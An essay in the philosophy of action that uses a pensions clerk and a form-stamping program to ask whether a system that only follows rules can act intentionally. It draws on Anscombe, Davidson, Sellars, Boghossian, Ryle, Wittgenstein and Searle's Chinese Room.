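# Intention, Understanding and Rule-Following: Can a System That Only Follows Rules Act Intentionally?

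## The question and the distinctions it needs

Intention is the state of being set on doing something. A person who intends to visit a friend on Thursday does more than wish for the visit or predict it. Intention matters outside philosophy because people and courts judge an act partly by whether someone did it on purpose. Philosophers of action disagree about what intention is. Some think intending is mainly knowing or believing something about what one is doing and why, while others think it is mainly deciding, assenting or willing. Their disagreement bears on machines because computer programs follow rules, and it is far from obvious that something that follows rules without understanding them can do anything on purpose.

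Suppose a clerk in a pensions office is working through a tray of forms, some of which have a small triangle in one corner. His rules tell him to stamp every form that has a triangle and pass the rest along unstamped, and he does this carefully. He does not know that the triangle means the applicant's contributions fall short, or that stamping the form denies the applicant a pension. In the next room, a program checks a camera scan of each form and triggers a mechanical stamp if there is a triangle in the corner. Both rooms produce the same stamped forms and the same refusals. What does the clerk do intentionally, and what does the program?

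Most people would probably say that the clerk stamps forms intentionally, that he does not intentionally refuse anyone a pension, and that the program does nothing intentionally. The obvious reasons for saying this about the program are that it does not understand what it is doing and that it only follows rules. But in some sense the clerk does not understand what he is doing either, and at work he also only follows rules.

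"Intentional" is also the adjective for intentionality, a technical term that means something different from intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as aboutness. A thought about a piano picks out a piano, and a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Intentions have this property, since an intention to stamp a form is about stamping a form. But memories and regrets have it too, and a person can regret last winter without intending to do anything. Will Bridewell uses the word in both senses, and has to distinguish them, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, a paper on what AI systems would need to have intentions.

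The triangle in the pensions office is about contributions, but only because the office gave it that meaning. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The program's internal record that a triangle is present is about the form in at least the same derived way. This doesn't mean that the program intends to stamp, since a railway timetable is about trains and has no intentions. But a system with no states about anything could not have an intention, because an intention has to be an intention to do something.

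### Three forms of intention

The modern discussion starts from *Intention* (1957), in which the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three uses of the idea. The first is intention for the future, as when the clerk intends on Sunday evening to clear his tray on Monday. The second is the intention with which someone acts, as when he stamps a form on Monday with the further intention of clearing the tray. The third is intentional action, or intention in what one is doing now, as when he stamps the form on purpose and not because his hand slipped. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word has a different meaning in each case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats explaining what unites the three as the field's main task.

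It matters which form a theory takes as basic. The American philosopher Donald Davidson changed his mind about this in the papers collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In 1963 he took acting with an intention as basic. He argued that the phrase "the intention with which he did it" only redescribes the act by giving the reason for it, and does not name a state of the person. He expected intending for the future to be easy to explain, but by 1978 he had found it the hardest of the three forms. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never start, so the intention can exist without any act to redescribe. Davidson called this pure intending and came to think the other forms depend on it.

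Which form of intention we start from affects whether we judge that the program has intentions. Intentional action is the easiest form to credit it with, because there is behaviour to point at. Intention for the future is harder, because on Sunday evening a job that the office has scheduled for Monday morning is only waiting in a queue. We could see the queued job as such an intention or as a delayed cause like the one in any alarm clock.

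### One act under several descriptions

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person can reject the question by answering "I was not aware I was doing that". The answer may be a lie, but if it is true, the person was not doing that intentionally. A person can also be aware of an act in one respect and unaware of it in another. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, reprints her example of a man sawing a plank. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act under different descriptions, and an act can be intentional under some true descriptions and not others. Davidson makes the same point with Hamlet, who intentionally kills the man behind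 the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although Polonius is that man.

The same is true of the clerk. If asked why he is stamping the form, he will say that it has a triangle on it. If asked why he is refusing a pension to the woman whose form it is, he will say, truthfully, that he didn't know he was. He performs a single act, which is intentional as a stamping and unintentional as a refusal.

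The refusal is still the clerk's action. On Davidson's criterion, a person is the agent of an act if there is at least one description under which he does it intentionally. A man who deliberately tips out a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, does not mean to spill coffee, but spilling it is his action. It would not be his action if somebody else jogged his hand and made him spill it. The clerk likewise stamps on purpose, and his stamping is the refusing, so he refuses the pension, though unintentionally.

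By Davidson's criterion, if the program's movements are not intentional under any description, it performs no actions, not even unintentional ones, and the refusals belong to the people who set it up or to nobody. The program would still be active in a weaker sense, at least the one in which a fire is active with respect to the log it burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes this sense from the one in which ants act when they build a nest, and notes that a long tradition reserves a further kind of action for people who knit sweaters and make phone calls.

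Suppose a colleague tells the clerk what the stamp does, and he goes on stamping. "I'm only doing my job," he says. Anscombe considered a similar case, in which a man pumps water into a house, knows that it will poison the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job of pumping. By her criteria, this is not an answer to "Why are you poisoning them?", which suggests that the poisoning is not intentional, though she immediately went on to ask whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention considers a man who is paid to pump and carries on after learning of the poison. It holds that he does poison the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm. On Anscombe's test, the clerk does not refuse pensions intentionally if he doesn't know he is refusing them,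 but whether knowing is enough to make the refusal intentional remains in dispute.

### Three things a rule-follower may not understand

To say that someone follows a rule without understanding is to say one of at least three things, and arguments about machines often slide between them. He may fail to understand

1. the rule itself,
2. the symbols that the rule deals with, or
3. the point or effect of following it.

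The clerk understands his rule. He could teach it to a replacement, he would notice if he had skipped a form, and he would know what to do with a smudged triangle. Another man might have been trained with a buzzer for years, until his arm came down by reflex whenever a triangle passed. His forms would look the same, but he need not know that there is anything to get right.

The clerk recognizes the triangle as a shape but doesn't know what it means, and he doesn't know what the stamp does. A clerk could also know one of these things without the other. He may have learned that stamped forms are refusals without knowing what the triangle stands for. Another clerk may know that the triangle stands for a shortfall in contributions but believe that the stamp only records the form's arrival. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by matching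 shapes against a rulebook, is about the meaning of symbols, and the man in it still understands his rules.

Each failure rules out different descriptions of the act. The clerk does not intentionally refuse a pension, because he does not know the effect of his stamp, and he does not intentionally act on a shortfall in someone's contributions, because he does not know what the triangle means. But he can intentionally stamp every form that has a triangle on it, because he needs only to recognise the shape, much as Anscombe's man can saw a plank on purpose without knowing the word "plank". The man with the reflex does not even grasp the rule, so he is not intentionally doing what the sheet says. If his arm is only twitching, there may be nothing he is doing intentionally.

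"It doesn't understand what it is doing" is therefore too vague to show that the program doesn't act intentionally. If the program only lacks knowledge of what the triangle means and what the stamp does, it is in the same position as the clerk, who does act intentionally. Anyone who treats the two differently has to show either that the program doesn't grasp even its rule or that it lacks something besides understanding, such as wanting or deciding.

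Awareness might be the missing item. Bridewell reports experiments by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe in which people expected an intentional action to involve an intention that leads to it, skill, and awareness that one is carrying out the intention. A beginner's lucky bullseye does not count because it lacks skill. Bridewell suggests that for an artificial system, the awareness requirement might be met if the system can report which intentions it is carrying out at a given moment. A program could easily write "stamping form 212 in order to clear the tray" to a log after every triangle, but that line would report an intention only if the program already had one.

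### Reasons as causes

The most widely held theory of intentional action is causal, and it comes from Davidson's 1963 paper. It relies on the notion of a pro-attitude, which is any state that favours an outcome: wanting it, valuing it, feeling bound to bring it about. Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, condenses the theory to three conditions. A person does something intentionally if and only if there is some feature such that

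1. the person has a pro-attitude towards actions with that feature,
2. the person believes that what he is doing has that feature, and
3. this attitude and this belief cause him, in the right way, to do it.

The clerk feels bound to follow the instructions on his sheet and believes that he would be following them by stamping this form. Together, these two states cause him to stamp it. He has no such pair of states about refusing pensions, so the theory leads to the same conclusion about him as before.

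The third condition is there because people can have reasons that they do not act on. Suppose the clerk would also be glad to annoy the man at the next desk, and knows that the thump of the stamp annoys him. He then has two reasons to stamp, but he may still stamp only because of the sheet. Davidson argued that non-causal theories have trouble explaining that "because". His own answer is that only one of the reasons caused the act.

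Davidson himself showed why the words "in the right way" matter. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not drop the man intentionally. This is the problem of deviant causes, and Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way in full. Later causal theorists have tried to do better by looking at what happens during the act. One proposal is that the desire must keep guiding the movement. Another is that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances, so that the climber would have let go differently if the rope had been sticky. Critics such as Anscombe thought the problem hopeless.

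Deviant causal chains, however, are not much of a problem for the program. The route from "triangle present" to the fall of the stamp is orderly, and a program that rechecks the paper and tries again when the stamp jams guides its movements more than the climber did. On the causal account, the open question is whether a stored rule counts as a pro-attitude and a record of a triangle counts as a belief.

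The 1963 theory also gives no account of what it is to intend something, since it explains intentional action without mentioning a state of intending. The gap shows even in simple cases, such as Bridewell's example of a person who reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee. Everyone agrees that he knocked it over unintentionally. Bridewell says this is because he never intended the act under that description, not because he did not know he was doing it. The same two explanations could be given for the clerk's refusal of the pension, because he neither knows he is refusing it nor has set out to do so.

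A cognitive account holds that intention is, or essentially involves, knowledge or belief about one's own action. On this account, finding out what the clerk intends mainly means finding out what he thinks he is doing or is going to do, and why.

A volitional account holds that intention is essentially an act or state of the will, such as deciding, committing oneself, or assenting (accepting a proposal as settled, not just having it in mind). On this account, even if the clerk knew everything about the stamp and its effects, what he intended would still depend on what he had decided or agreed to do.

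## Obeying a rule and merely conforming to one

A clerk and a man with a trained reflex stamp the same forms, as a written rule requires. Both conform to the rule, because conforming only means behaving as the rule requires, whatever the cause. The clerk also obeys it, because he understands what it requires and intends to comply. Anyone who says that a program "only follows rules" has to say whether it obeys them or merely conforms to them, and even in the clerk's case it is hard to say what obeying consists of.

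Something can conform to a rule without following it. Yamada (2010) points out in *Rule Following* that a person who sweats in the heat conforms to the rule "sweat when hot", and a sugar cube that dissolves in water conforms to the rule "dissolve in water". Boghossian (2008) adds in *Epistemic Rules* that any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules. The clerk's stamping this week also conforms to the rule "stamp the forms with triangles until Friday, and after that stamp the others", but nobody would say he has been following it. Conversely, people can follow a rule and fail to conform to it. In one of Yamada's cases, someone follows the rule to take a pill every six hours but takes one every five because her watch runs fast. The difference between following a rule and conforming to it must therefore lie in why the person acts.

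"Following" is the usual word in this literature, and it is vaguer than "obeying". Someone follows a rule if he acts as he does because of it, in some sense of "because" that does not apply to sweating. To obey a rule, he must also have it in mind and intend to comply with it. Several philosophers have argued that following a rule cannot always involve obeying it, because that would lead to an infinite regress.

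### Rules for using words

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars was interested in how anyone learns a language. Sellars (1954), in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, started from the plausible idea that learning a language is learning to obey its rules, and then refuted it:

1. Learning to use a language is learning to obey its rules.
2. A rule about how to use a word is a sentence that mentions the word, so it belongs to a language for talking about the first language.
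3. To obey the rule, a learner must understand that sentence, so he must already be able to use this second language.
4. By step 1, he can only have learned the second language by obeying its rules, which are sentences of a third language, and so on.

If it worked this way, nobody could learn a first language. Huemer (2020) notes in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* that, by the same argument, we can't suppose that people created language by laying down its rules. We can imagine chess beginning when someone wrote out its rules, but anyone who wrote out the rules of language would already have had a language.

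Sellars then tried replacing "obey" with "conform". A child conforms to the rule for "red" if she says "red" when people show her red things and ask for the colour. She needs no words for talking about words, so the regress doesn't start. But now the rule plays no more part in what she says than it would in her sweating in the heat. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) quotes a related objection from the philosopher Robert Brandom, that an account that mentions only regularities may leave no room for the difference between what people do and what it is correct to do. If the child starts calling oranges red as well, her behaviour has a new regularity, and nothing in that regularity makes this a mistake.

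Sellars's solution was a third category, pattern-governed behaviour, which he illustrated with the dance of the bees. A bee returning from a clover field turns and wiggles in a complicated pattern. It seems right to say that each wiggle occurs because of its place in the dance, but absurd to say that the bee has the whole dance in view and wiggles in order to complete it. Sellars explained the "because" by evolution. At first, some bees happened to move in this pattern, and none of their wiggles occurred because of the dance. The "wiring diagram" that produced the pattern helped groups of bees to survive, and natural selection spread it through the population. Today's bees therefore wiggle as they do because of the dance, although no bee ever intended to dance.

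Training can do within one lifetime what selection did for the bees. Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes Sellars's 1974 definition of pattern-governed behaviour as behaviour that shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it and extinguished the tendency to depart from it, not because of an intention to produce it. For example, a child's elders are pleased when she calls a tomato red and correct her when she calls an orange red. She need not know the rule, though her elders may. Later, when she can talk about words, she can obey rules for using them, in the full sense of "obey".

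Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what the rule-governed moves in a language are. This seems fair. A biologist can identify the function of the bees' dance, but it is much less obvious which of the countless patterns in a child's speech her elders are reinforcing. Still, the pattern-governed category is useful in the pensions office. The man whose arm comes down by reflex does more than conform, because his arm falls at triangles as a result of years of buzzing that strengthened this response and weakened others. His stamping is therefore pattern-governed, even though he doesn't do it on purpose.

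### A rule for answering email

Sellars's regress concerns learners who do not have a language yet. Boghossian argues that a similar difficulty arises even for an adult who understands the rule. His example is a rule to answer any email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives.

On Boghossian's account, a man who answers an email at once is following a rule to do so only if he has accepted that rule, and his acceptance both explains his reply and is his reason for it. Acceptance also sets a standard, so he goes wrong by his own standard if he delays. If a colleague had programmed his brain to answer emails in a zombie-like way, he would not be following the rule, because it would not be his reason for replying. The reason need not be a good one. A gambler who thinks that black is due after a run of reds is following a bad rule, but his acceptance of it still makes sense of his bet.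 A calculator has no reasons, but Boghossian allows that its internalised rule for addition explains its answers, and that it follows the rule in this thinner sense.

What is it to accept a rule? The obvious answer is that it is to intend to comply with it. Boghossian calls this the Intention View, and agrees that it describes some cases correctly, such as a man who adopts a policy about email and acts on it. But consider how he gets from the policy to the message in front of him:

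1. He intends to answer every email as soon as it arrives.
2. He notices that this is an email that has just arrived.
3. He concludes that he should answer this one now.

His intention is general and does not mention this message, so he has to infer that the message falls under it. According to Boghossian, making an inference also means following a rule, roughly "From 'If C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". On the Intention View, he can follow that rule only if he intends to comply with it. Because this second intention is also general, applying it requires another inference, which follows another rule, and this regress prevents him from ever answering the email.

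Boghossian condenses the problem into five claims that cannot all be true:

1. People can follow rules.
2. Following a rule is acting on one's acceptance of it.
3. Accepting a rule is being in a mental state, such as an intention, that has the general rule as its content.
4. Acting on such a state involves an inference to what it requires in the present case.
5. Making an inference involves following a rule.

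Boghossian also argues against giving up claim 3, though it looks like the easiest to reject. He argues that accepting a rule can't be only a disposition, a tendency to do what the rule requires. People are disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions do not match the rule. The rule also covers cases too long for anyone to take in, and nobody has a disposition to respond correctly to those. Finally, following a rule should explain why someone is disposed to act as it requires, which it could not do if it were simply that disposition. Appealing to brain states doesn't help either. A brain state that represents the general rule needs an inference to apply it, and a brain state that doesn't represent the rule is another disposition. Boghossian ends by wondering whether to reject claim 4 and treat applying a rule as basic, with no further explanation, but he is not sure that this makes sense.

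Others are more hopeful. Reiland (2024) surveys the replies in *Rule-Following II*. Alexander Miller also rejects claim 4. On his view, the man moves from his policy to his reply through a causal transition that custom and training sustain, without any inference. Reiland finds this unsatisfactory because the man seems to take his policy and the arrival of the message as support for replying, as people do when they infer. Reiland thinks it more promising to reject claim 5, because the claim that we turn to a rule for guidance every time we draw a conclusion over-intellectualises inference. His suggestion seems better because it leaves the ordinary description of the man's reasoning intact. But on either reply, the man at some point goes from the general to the particular with no further rule to guide him.

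### The tortoise and the chess player

Lewis Carroll published a regress of much the same shape in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles writes three sentences in a notebook, in substance these:

- (A) If two things both equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle both equal some third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The tortoise accepts A and B, and challenges Achilles to make him accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants this once Achilles has written it down as C, but asks why he should now accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants this too, and Achilles writes it down as D. Months later, Achilles is still writing, and by the tortoise's count they have reached a thousand and one steps.

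Carroll's tortoise eventually accepts every premise that Achilles puts to him but never draws the conclusion, and adding another premise cannot make him draw it. Boghossian reads Carroll as asking what justifies our rules of inference, and considers his own problem more basic because it arises even for someone who follows a bad rule. In both cases, though, the rule becomes one more thing to take into account, and the reasoner still has to apply it.

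The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this a general point about intelligence. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked the doctrine that people act intelligently only if they first consider propositions about how to act. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them by heart but may still play stupidly, because he may not think of the right maxim at the right moment or may not see how it applies to the position on the board.

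Saying that the stupid player needs to consider his maxims more intelligently leads to a regress, because people can also consider a maxim well or badly. If every intelligent act owed its intelligence to an earlier act of intelligent considering, that act would need a still earlier one, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world where no one can get a loan because no one has any money. His second regress concerns the gap between considering a maxim and carrying it out. Whatever bridges the gap must both understand the maxim and set the body moving. According to the doctrine, no single thing can do both, so the bridge splits into a part that considers and a part that executes, with a new gap between them. Some philosophers thought volitions bridged the gap, but Ryle rejected volitions too.

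Ryle held that knowing a rule is knowing how to do something. People who know a rule of inference show it by drawing valid conclusions and by avoiding, spotting and correcting fallacies, even if they have never heard of formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* notes that by "knowledge-that" Ryle meant considering instructions in order to guide one's actions. His regress argument therefore does not refute present-day philosophers who hold that skill is a state of grasping certain propositions, which a person need not call to mind before acting. They still have to explain what is wrong with the stupid chess player, who seems to grasp the propositions but can't use them.

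### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

The rule on the clerk's sheet is to stamp every form with a triangle. Suppose he had to interpret this rule before he could act on it. With enough ingenuity, he could find an interpretation on which stamping only the blank forms accords with the rule, perhaps by reading "with a triangle" as "with a triangle missing". If any stamping can be made to accord with the rule, any stamping can also be made to conflict with it, and the rule gives him no guidance. A second sheet explaining the first would not help, because he would have to interpret that one too.

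Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), took this to reveal a misunderstanding. He wrote that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People show this grasp by what they do in actual cases, where we say that they are obeying the rule or going against it. They can often give reasons for going on as they do, but they soon run out of reasons. If asked why he stamped a form marked with a smudged triangle, the clerk can say that the mark has three corners. If asked why he calls those corners, he will probably have nothing to add. At that point Wittgenstein was inclined to say "This is simply what I do". He also wrote "I obey the rule blindly".

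Readers disagree about what "blindly" means. Boghossian takes it to mean that, at the most basic level, accepting a rule cannot be a state of mind that spells out what the rule requires. Reiland reports that Miller takes it to mean only that no interpretation comes between the rule and the act, so the clerk can intend to comply with the sheet and act directly on that intention. Miller's reading better fits the passage about grasping a rule, because Wittgenstein proposes there to reserve the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

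A person who follows a rule blindly need not be like the man with the reflex on either reading. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, compares someone following a rule out of habit to a cowboy riding behind his herd. The cowboy may only stroll along singing, but he is in control as long as he would notice a straying animal and bring it back. The clerk is likewise in control while he works and thinks about lunch, provided that an odd-looking mark would make him stop and check. And when he does attend to his work, he need not do it by doing something else first. A child learning to tie her laces moves her fingers one way and then the other on purpose, whereas an adult intentionally ties the laces without thinking about her fingers. Pettit thinks that we follow our most basic rules intentionally in this direct way.

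The regresses show that knowing propositions, even when the rule is one of them, cannot by itself explain how someone follows the rule. At some point people must follow rules without consulting a rule. This is awkward for a cognitive account of intention, on which the clerk's stamping is supposed to follow from his knowledge of his rule and of the form in front of him. A volitional account has the same difficulty. The tortoise assents to premise after premise, and Boghossian's man has already made up his mind about his email. Further assent or a further decision would help them no more than further knowledge. On both accounts, an agent also needs an ability to apply what he knows or has decided, and this ability cannot consist in knowing or deciding something else.

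### A processor executing an instruction

A processor does not consult a rule about how to carry out its instructions either. When the code for "add" arrives, it sets switches in the circuit, and the circuit outputs the sum. The processor does not have to work out that the instruction applies. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor used this sort of point against Ryle's kind of objection in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). He imagined a little man in the head who reads out instructions for tying one's shoes. The little man only stands in for mechanisms that psychology cannot yet describe. The instructions eventually come down to elementary operations, which the nervous system performs without further instructions.

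If human rule-following also ends in something people simply do, we cannot disqualify the processor for consulting no rule. John Searle has other reasons for denying that computers follow rules as people do. But acting without consulting a rule doesn't show that the processor follows one, since the sugar cube consults nothing either.

Wittgenstein's blind rule-follower differs from the sugar cube because he can make mistakes. Wittgenstein says that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. He describes a teacher who shows a pupil how to continue a pattern, lets him try, and influences him by agreement, rejection and encouragement. The pupil eventually acts without reasons, but by then there is a right way to continue, and he has learned to respond when someone corrects him.

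Suppose that a fault makes a processor return 5 when it adds 68 and 57. The circuit is doing exactly what a circuit in that condition does. We call the answer an error because the designers meant the circuit to add. If we go only by what the processor does, we could say that it is correctly computing "quaddition", Saul Kripke's example of a rival rule, which gives the same results as addition for small numbers and 5 for all others. In his commentary on Wittgenstein, Kripke considered the suggestion that a machine's operations could settle which rule is in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists this among the proposals that he rejected.

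A dispositional account of rule-following can allow for some error. Yamada offers a first sketch, which he calls inadequate, on which someone follows the rule "if C, do A" if he would do A whenever it seemed to him that C. Such a person goes wrong when things are not as they seem. The program in the pensions office could go wrong in a similar way, by recording a triangle where there is only a coffee stain. But this counts as a mistake only if the program is supposed to record triangles, and so far that standard comes only from the office.

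Training or selection might supply the missing standard. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that learned by reward to coordinate on a task and came to use signals in regular ways. Their behaviour was consistent with a rule for encoding their own state with a particular signal, though nobody had stated this rule and the agents did not represent it as one. This is pattern-governed behaviour by Sellars's definition. If an agent's signal departs from the uses that the reward strengthened, we can call it a mistake without asking what a designer had in mind for each signal. The system can also improve because failure changes what it does next, whereas a processor that merely executes instructions carries out its millionth addition in the same way whatever came of the earlier ones.

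Selection can give even an ordinary chip a standard of correctness, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Engineers test chips and throw away designs that add wrongly, so a processor's circuits are there partly because they add, much as the bee's wiring is there because of the dance. But the chip cannot change when someone corrects it, and a single bee may not be able to either. The child and the artificial agents can, at least while they are learning.

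Some authors set a stricter condition for following a rule. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following the rule requires belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses Gubelmann's claim that training on human feedback brings language models into practices of this kind. It replies that people can use a system within their norms without the system taking part in them, since taking part requires experience, intentionality and accountability. But if a learner had to meet these conditions before being trained in any norm, a small child might fail too. She is hardly accountable for calling an orange red, and she becomes capable of being accountable partly by being corrected.

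Others can correct or criticise someone by a rule he isn't following. Boghossian describes a man called Peter who throws a charity's envelope away unopened. We can criticise him by a rule about considering such appeals, but he wasn't following that rule or any other. How someone handles his own mistakes is a closer sign that he is following a rule. Ryle's reasoner detects his fallacies and Pettit's habitual rule-follower stops at a red flag, while Huemer thinks that genuine rule-followers keep adjusting their behaviour to that of others in their community. The office could replace its program with one that learns from every refusal a supervisor overturns. That program would be open to correction, as the man with the buzzer was. The clerk can also notice that he has stamped a form with no triangle, and take it out of the tray because the rule did not call for a stamp. If the new program retrieved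 such forms too, we would still have to ask whether it did so because it grasped the rule or because training had added retrieval to the pattern.

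## Following instructions without knowing what they mean

John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that running a program does not by itself produce understanding. Searle's target was a program by the Yale researcher Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he did not, because Schank's team had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the program understood the story.

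Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this by imagining that he did the program's work himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by shape, and for which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually he works so well, and the rules are so good, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

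Retellings of Searle's Chinese room often leave out how much the man inside understands. Searle stipulates that the man understands the rules as well as any other native speaker of English. He knows what it is to match two shapes, and he could notice that he had picked up the wrong symbol. He doesn't know what the Chinese symbols mean, or that they are questions and answers.

### What the man does on purpose

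Searle was writing about understanding, but his case also applies to action. Suppose someone passes in a question about whether the man in the story ate his hamburger. The man in the room looks up the shapes and hands back a symbol that means "no". He intentionally matches the symbols and hands one back, but he does not intentionally tell anyone that the hamburger went uneaten. Likewise, the clerk intentionally applies the stamp but does not intentionally issue a refusal.

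The clerk does refuse the pension, though unintentionally, because the office's rules make his stamp a refusal whatever he thinks it is. The man in the room may not answer questions even unintentionally. Answering may be like promising, which nobody can do without meaning to. A parrot that squawks "no" at the right moment hasn't answered anyone. If answering must be intentional, the man only produces slips of paper that other people take for answers.

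Now suppose the people outside tell him that they are sending in questions and he is sending back the answers. He understands no more Chinese than before, but he can now answer questions on purpose. Similarly, a traveller can apologise on purpose by handing over a card that a friend has written for him in a language he can't read. The man in the room still can't intentionally say that the hamburger went uneaten, because he doesn't know that is what the symbol means.

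### The missing premise

In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), Searle spelled out the reasoning behind the room. Its core is three premises:

1. A program is purely formal. It consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape, whatever they mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts and wishes are about things.
3. Form does not suffice for content.

It follows that no program is enough by itself to give a system a mind. Searle regards premise 1 as true by definition, premise 2 as an obvious fact, and premise 3 as a conceptual truth that the room only helps us see.

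Premise 3 is the controversial one. Rapaport (1988) rejects it in *To Think or Not to Think*, a review of Searle's book. He thinks a symbol gets its meaning from its links to other symbols, including those that represent what the senses take in. Linking symbols is a formal operation, and Rapaport suspects that people who know what "hamburger" means have nothing more than such links.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a parody of Searle's argument by the philosopher David Chalmers: recipes are purely formal, form does not suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe does not suffice for making a cake. Chalmers's point is that a running program, like a recipe being carried out, is a physical process with effects that a written text can't have. Searle had already replied to this sort of point in 1980. He argued that the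 program doesn't account for whatever else a particular machine can do, because the same program could run on water pipes or on a man who speaks only English. This seems reasonable, since a recipe calls for flour and a program doesn't call for any particular material. But it also limits Searle's conclusion, because it leaves open what a machine might have in addition to its program.

Nothing in premises 1 to 3 mentions action. To conclude that a computer does not act intentionally, we need a further premise. The obvious candidate is that nobody acts intentionally without understanding what he is bringing about. This is false of many people:

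- In 1948, Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for playing chess, a set of simple instructions in English for a person to carry out. The operator needn't know that chess exists. He can write "N-KB3" on a slip of paper on purpose without knowing that he is moving a knight.
- During the Second World War, Turing wrote programs for human "computers", who worked on German ciphers without needing to know what the programs were doing. They still did their calculations intentionally.
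- In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and spend four hours doing small calculations and passing on the results. They learn the next day that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. Each student calculated on purpose, but none of them translated on purpose.

We could weaken the premise to say that nobody does something intentionally under a description if he has no idea that the description applies. That is plausible, and it requires very little understanding. A human computer in wartime who knew only that her sums helped the war effort could help it intentionally without knowing how. But the weaker premise shows only that a computer that doesn't understand Chinese doesn't intentionally say things in Chinese. It might still match symbols intentionally, as the man does.

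Searle's argument needs a further premise to show that running a program is not enough for doing anything intentionally. The premise is that whatever acts intentionally has an intention, and that every intention has content because it is an intention to do something. This is hard to deny. Together with Searle's conclusion, it implies that a program by itself can't make a system act intentionally under any description. But the Chinese room adds little support here, because the man in it has thoughts and intentions of his own. The argument therefore has to depend on premise 3, and it applies to actual computers only if they have nothing relevant besides their programs.

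### Does anything else in the room answer?

Even if the man doesn't answer the questions, the system he belongs to might. According to the systems reply, that system also includes the rulebook, the paper and the stores of symbols, and as a whole it understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorise everything and do the work in his head, perhaps outdoors. The whole system is then in him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

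This response assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball even if the person can't solve them. David Cole argues that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't give the man's height or his breakfast, and his beliefs and desires won't influence it. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, it belongs to someone other than the man, so we can't infer from his ignorance whether that understanding exists.

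Cole's "if" is important. Searle complains that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right outputs, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute. By that standard, he says, his stomach would understand too, since it also takes things in and processes them in ways we could describe as a program. Both complaints seem fair, because neither the man's ignorance nor the quality of the answers settles whether somebody is answering. In Mickevich's story, the stadium produced a correct translation, but we needn't suppose that the crowd meant to translate anything.

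To answer on purpose, a system would presumably need a goal. The philosopher Georges Rey describes a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, and makes decisions based on goals and a picture of how things are. He argues that we could explain its behaviour only by attributing to it what we attribute to a Chinese speaker. Such a system is a better candidate for an agent than Schank's program, which, as Searle describes it, produces answers without making any decisions based on a goal.

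The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot that has a camera and limbs. Its supporters concede that a computer shut up in a room understands nothing, but think its symbols could acquire meaning through their connections with the world. Searle replies by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. When the arm goes up, he says, the man inside "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm". Searle thinks the robot doesn't intend to move it either, because the robot moves only as a result of its wiring and program.

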